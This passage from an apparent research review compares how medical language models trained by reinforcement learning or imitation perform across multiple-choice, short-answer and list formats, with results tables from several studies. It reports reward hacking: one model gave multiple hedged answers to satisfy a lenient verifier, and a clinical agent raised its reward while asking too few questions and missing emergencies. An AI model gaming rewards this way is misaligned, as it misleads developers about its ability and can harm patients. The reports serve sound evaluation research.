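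The table gives average scores on MedQA, MedMCQA, MedXpertQA and the health questions in MMLU-Pro. GPT-4.1-mini marked the short answers and lists, and a list counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in it. "Imitation" means supervised fine-tuning on correct answers written by a larger model, Qwen3-30B.

| Training of the 7B model | Multiple choice (%) | Short answer (%) | Ranked list (%) |
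|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 43.2 | 40.0 |
| AlphaMed, reinforcement learning on multiple choice | 40.5 | 9.5 | 19.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on multiple choice | 39.3 | 46.3 | 40.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on short answers | 36.8 | 25.2 | 3.6 |
| Imitation on multiple choice | 39.6 | 48.0 | 57.7 |
| Imitation on short answers | 37.7 | 46.6 | 51.2 |

Scores are safer to compare within a column than across a row, because some questions don't work without their answer options and were dropped in the conversion. The MedMCQA test shrank from 6,150 questions to 2,180.

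Taveekitworachai and colleagues' own multiple-choice model does about as well as AlphaMed on multiple choice, but the two models' short-answer scores differ by 37 points. A developer who tested only multiple choice could not have told them apart. Just as surprisingly, the model trained on short answers did much worse on them than the model with no medical training.

Neither of two known training differences alone explains why AlphaMed did worse than the model trained by Taveekitworachai and colleagues. AlphaMed trained for about twice as many steps, and its reward didn't check the response format. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues tried each change separately on their own model, it still scored 46.2% on short answers without the format check and 45.1% with twice the training. The two changes together might explain the gap, or the cause could be some other difference between the training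 runs.

### Lost knowledge or unreadable output

A low score can mean that the model no longer knows the answer, or that it writes the answer in a form the marker can't read or won't accept. The untrained model clearly gave answers the marker couldn't read. It scored 13.4% on multiple choice, below the roughly 17% expected from random guessing, although it answered 43.2% of the short-answer questions correctly. Asking it to reason first raised its multiple-choice score to 31.2%, so a better prompt could have provided about 18 of the 26 points that multiple-choice training seemed to add.

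The 7-billion-parameter version of Chen and colleagues' medical model scored only 3.8% when asked for short answers but 35.7% when asked for a list. Taveekitworachai and colleagues found that the model often ignored the requested format, so their software found no answer to mark. Lost knowledge is unlikely to explain the low score, since the model could still give that knowledge in a list.

AlphaMed's low score also comes partly from how it responds. A prompt that asked for reasoning raised its short-answer score by 15 points, to 24.5%, without teaching it any medicine. Further reinforcement learning on short answers raised the score to 38.4%. This gain is weaker evidence that the model already had the knowledge, because the extra training may have taught it some medicine.

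The short-answer model had learned to exploit its reward. The training program accepted any final answer that contained the text of the answer key, so the model often gave several answers instead of one. The judge used in testing had instructions to reject such answers. When the researchers repeated the training with a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning, the short-answer score stayed at about 25%, but the list score rose from 3.6% to 49.9%, so the model evidently still knew a good deal of medicine.

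An answer that hedges between four diseases is bad for the user whether it comes from a bad response habit or from lost knowledge, but the two problems need different remedies. A developer can fix the habit with a new prompt or a stricter verifier, while lost knowledge requires different training data or an earlier copy of the model. Reading 100 failed answers and sorting them into wrong, correct but rejected, and missing would show which problem is more common.

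### Why no simple rule about format holds

It would be convenient if developers could just train in the format they want the model to use, or if multiple-choice training always damaged open answers. Taveekitworachai and colleagues repeated the training from five other starting points, and the results contradict both rules. These are the short-answer scores:

| Starting model | Before (%) | After multiple-choice training (%) | After short-answer training (%) |
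|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.2 | 46.3 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7 | 36.5 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.2 | 46.1 | 45.0 |
| OpenThinker3-7B, a general reasoning model | 31.0 | 40.9 | 39.8 |
| m1-7B, a medical reasoning model | 39.0 | 41.7 | 45.5 |
| AlphaMed-7B | 9.5 | 18.6 | 38.4 |

Multiple-choice training improved short answers for five of the six models. Short-answer training improved them for three models and made them worse for the other three. The three that improved were already reasoning models. Perhaps their existing reasoning ability made them less likely to exploit the loose reward, but six models are too few to establish a pattern.

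These results also differ from those of Liu, Li and colleagues, who found that multiple-choice training made two small image models worse at open questions. The studies used different subjects, models and verifiers, so either result could be typical, and a developer has to test each new model in every format that matters.

The paper's conclusion has changed. The first version, from September 2025, contains the scores in both tables and concludes that reinforcement learning makes models more robust to a change of format than imitation does. In January 2026, the researchers revised the paper and renamed it *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models*. The new abstract reports that models trained by imitation behave more stably across formats, while those trained by reinforcement learning are often more brittle, with results that depend heavily on the reward. Across 15 models,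 the robustness score ranged from 35% to 100%.

Most of the original figures already fit the new conclusion. For both multiple-choice and short-answer training, the researchers' imitation model scored higher in every column than their reinforcement learning model trained on the same format, though by less than a point on multiple choice. Training on ranked lists was the exception. The imitation model trained on them answered nearly everything with a list and scored 1.2% on short answers. The imitation models also had an advantage unrelated to the method, because they learned from the worked answers of a model four times their size.

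Training on several formats at once may work better. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 exam questions from many subjects as multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each. They counted a question as fully solved only if the model got most of the wordings right in all four formats.

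GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, fully solved 12.1% of the test questions before training and 19.6% after supervised fine-tuning on all four formats. Fine-tuning on multiple choice alone mainly raised the multiple-choice score and left the share of fully solved questions about the same. Rewriting only 30% of the training questions often gave most of the benefit.

These were supervised experiments, and reinforcement learning would still need a reliable verifier for the open versions. Human reviewers also judged that about 8% of a sample of rewrites failed to preserve the original answer, so even a perfect model couldn't have fully solved every question.

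### Altered questions

*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on seven versions of questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU. One version is the original and one has no answer options. Each of the other five moves the correct option to position D, removes the option letters, replaces the letters with Roman numerals, asks for all the incorrect options, or replaces the correct option with "None of the provided options".

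GPT-5-mini scored over 80% on six of the seven versions of the questions, but it answered all seven versions correctly for only about 60% of the questions. MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, scored between 60% and 70% on most versions but answered all seven correctly for fewer than 7% of the questions. Larger models were more reliable, while medically tuned models were no more reliable than general ones.

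That comparison is weaker evidence about training than a before-and-after test, because the models differ in size, age and design as well as in medical tuning. It also covers medical tuning in general, not reinforcement learning on exam questions. Still, a developer can't assume that a medical model will handle unfamiliar wording better just because it was trained on more medical material.

Much of the apparent unreliability comes from the version of the questions in which "None of the provided options" is correct. On that version, GPT-5-mini's score fell to about 64% and MedGemma-4B's to about 6%. MedGemma-4B could answer about 70% of the same questions when given no options, which suggests that the drop reflects a bias against that option more than an inability to answer the questions.

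The same doubt applies to a better-known study in *JAMA Network Open*. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, researchers led by Suhana Bedi replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". They wanted to force models to reason instead of recognizing a familiar pattern, according to PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*. Accuracy fell, and the researchers concluded that the models weren't ready for clinical work.

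The fall shows that high MedQA scores depend partly on the usual format, but not that the models were only matching patterns. A model could work out the right diagnosis, fail to find it among the options and choose the closest one. Asking the same questions without options would help separate these explanations. The sample also had only 68 usable questions, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of nearly 10 points.

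The other 32 questions were dropped because a clinician couldn't confirm that "None of the other answers" was the only correct choice. In some of them, the original second-best option had presumably become a reasonable answer. Altering the questions automatically, without that check, could have left nearly a third of the test with wrong answer keys.

Other alterations are closer to what happens in a hospital. In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), clinicians validated changes to MedQA questions, such as adding medically irrelevant details. Real notes are full of such details, which exam writers tend to leave out.

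Changing the order of the options can greatly affect a model's answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested the 4- and 27-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma on MedMCQA and PubMedQA. Shuffling the options changed the prediction 59.1% of the time and lowered accuracy by up to 27.4 points. A developer can run this check in an afternoon, and a model that fails it isn't ready for the more expensive tests.

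A model should also be able to recover from an early mistake. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that puts a wrong answer at the beginning of a model's response and then asks the model to reconsider. The accuracy of MedReason, a medical model, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%. Accuracy fell less for models trained with reinforcement learning and for larger general models. This is mildly encouraging for reinforcement learning, but the models also differed in other ways, so the training method may not be the reason.

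### Open clinical work before and after training

The ideal experiment would train one model only on exam-style questions and have physicians grade its open answers from before and after training. No published study appears to have done this. In the closest result, from Qiu and colleagues, training on a mixture of multiple-choice and short-answer questions slightly lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on doctor-patient conversations.

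Training directly on open answers can greatly raise scores on open tasks, at least when a model does the marking. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) reports that rubric rewards raised a model's score on HealthBench Hard from 0.199 to 0.446. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the same model's score to almost zero. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench Hard by 32.7 points, to 39.0. Neither result shows that exam practice improves open work, because the models practised the kind of answer that earns marks on the test.

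*ConRub-Med* also provides evidence of transfer in the opposite direction. Qwen3-4B's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, rose by 17.4 points. Training on medical questions seems unlikely to teach a model that much physics and chemistry, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning or more readable answers.

Hua and colleagues found no such benefit. After reinforcement learning on open pathology cases, Qwen2.5-7B's score went from 53.5% to 52.5% on the English MedQA questions and from 82.8% to 82.9% on the Chinese ones. The training did no obvious harm to the model's general medical knowledge. But exam scores are a poor way to detect better diagnosis if diagnosis can improve without changing them.

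Correlations between tests can't replace these experiments, because they don't show that training which raises one score will raise the other. Models that do well on exams tend to do well on open questions, largely because bigger and newer models are better at both. The medical models m1 and AlphaMed have the same starting model and similar multiple-choice scores, 39.3% and 40.5%, but m1 scores 39.0% on short answers and AlphaMed 9.5%.

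### Law and science

*LEXam* (2025) would suit a before-and-after test in law because it contains both open and multiple-choice questions from 340 law exams. A developer could train a model on multiple-choice questions from some courses, then test it on open questions from the same courses and from others. If only the multiple-choice scores improved, the training would have taught the model little that is useful to clients.

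None of the legal training studies described here compares a model's open legal work before and after training. Lin and colleagues came closest when they had legal professionals rate the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Chinese judicial exam questions, but the ratings compared two ways of training the model.

Comparing models with people on the open questions is harder. *LEXam* reports that law students write concisely and under time pressure, and that its judge models' scores match experts' marks less well when a person wrote the answer. Comparing a model before and after training largely avoids this problem, unless the training greatly changes the length or style of its answers. A doctoral-level jurist appeared to do better than the reasoning models of the time on 30 multiple-choice questions about Swiss law, but this was only one person taking a very short test.

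In science, the closest evidence comes from Chen, Lin and colleagues, who trained a small Qwen3 model on questions that can be marked by rules. Its scores rose by between 4 and 5 points on both GPQA Diamond and the version without answer options. This looks like modest transfer from exam-style training to free answers, but the model's starting score on the version without options is in doubt here too, and the higher starting figure would turn the gain on that version into a loss.

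A free-response exam is also very different from laboratory work. For the *E. coli* experiment with the broken *lacI* gene, a more realistic task would be to propose the next experiment and say which results would support each explanation. Biologists could mark the proposals without knowing which came from the trained model. Running the proposed experiments would be an even better test, but much slower.

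### Choosing what to ask

Doctors have to decide what to ask and when to stop, which exam cases don't test because they supply the relevant findings. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained MedGemma-4B on simulated medication refills, emergency diagnosis and dose adjustment. The model could request findings before choosing an action, with a small penalty for each request.

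When the reward depended only on the outcome, GRPO often raised the average reward while making the model worse at gathering information. The model sometimes asked a single question and then acted, which worked for common cases but missed rare emergencies. In the diagnostic task, extra reward for questions that reduced uncertainty gave better results across three training runs. The evidence on emergencies is limited because the diagnostic test set contained only two high-risk cases, and none of the patients were real.

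### What carried over

The table lists before-and-after results unless it says otherwise.

| Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B on MedQA multiple choice | New multiple-choice health questions | About 8 points above supervised fine-tuning (a comparison of two training methods) |
| Qwen2.5-7B on multiple choice (AlphaMed) | Short medical answers | Fell from 43.2% to 9.5%, partly because of how it responded |
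| Qwen2.5-7B on multiple choice (second team) | Short medical answers | Rose from 43.2% to 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B on short answers | Short medical answers | Fell from 43.2% to 25.2% after it exploited the reward |
| GLM4-9B on four formats, by imitation | The same question in all four formats | Rose from 12.1% to 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B on multiple choice and short answers | Doctor-patient conversations | Fell from 0.729 to 0.693 |
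| Qwen2.5-7B on judicial exam cases | Reasoning rated by legal professionals | Unknown, with no rating from before training |
| Qwen3-4B on checkable science questions | Science questions without options | Rose from 16.3% to 20.8%, but the starting score is uncertain |
| Qwen2.5-7B on open diagnosis | MedQA multiple choice, in English | Almost unchanged, 53.5% to 52.5% |
| Qwen3-4B on open medical answers, with rubrics | HealthBench Hard and GPQA Diamond | Rose by 32.7 and 17.4 points |
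| MedGemma-4B on the outcomes of simulated cases | Gathering information before acting | Often worse, despite a higher average reward |
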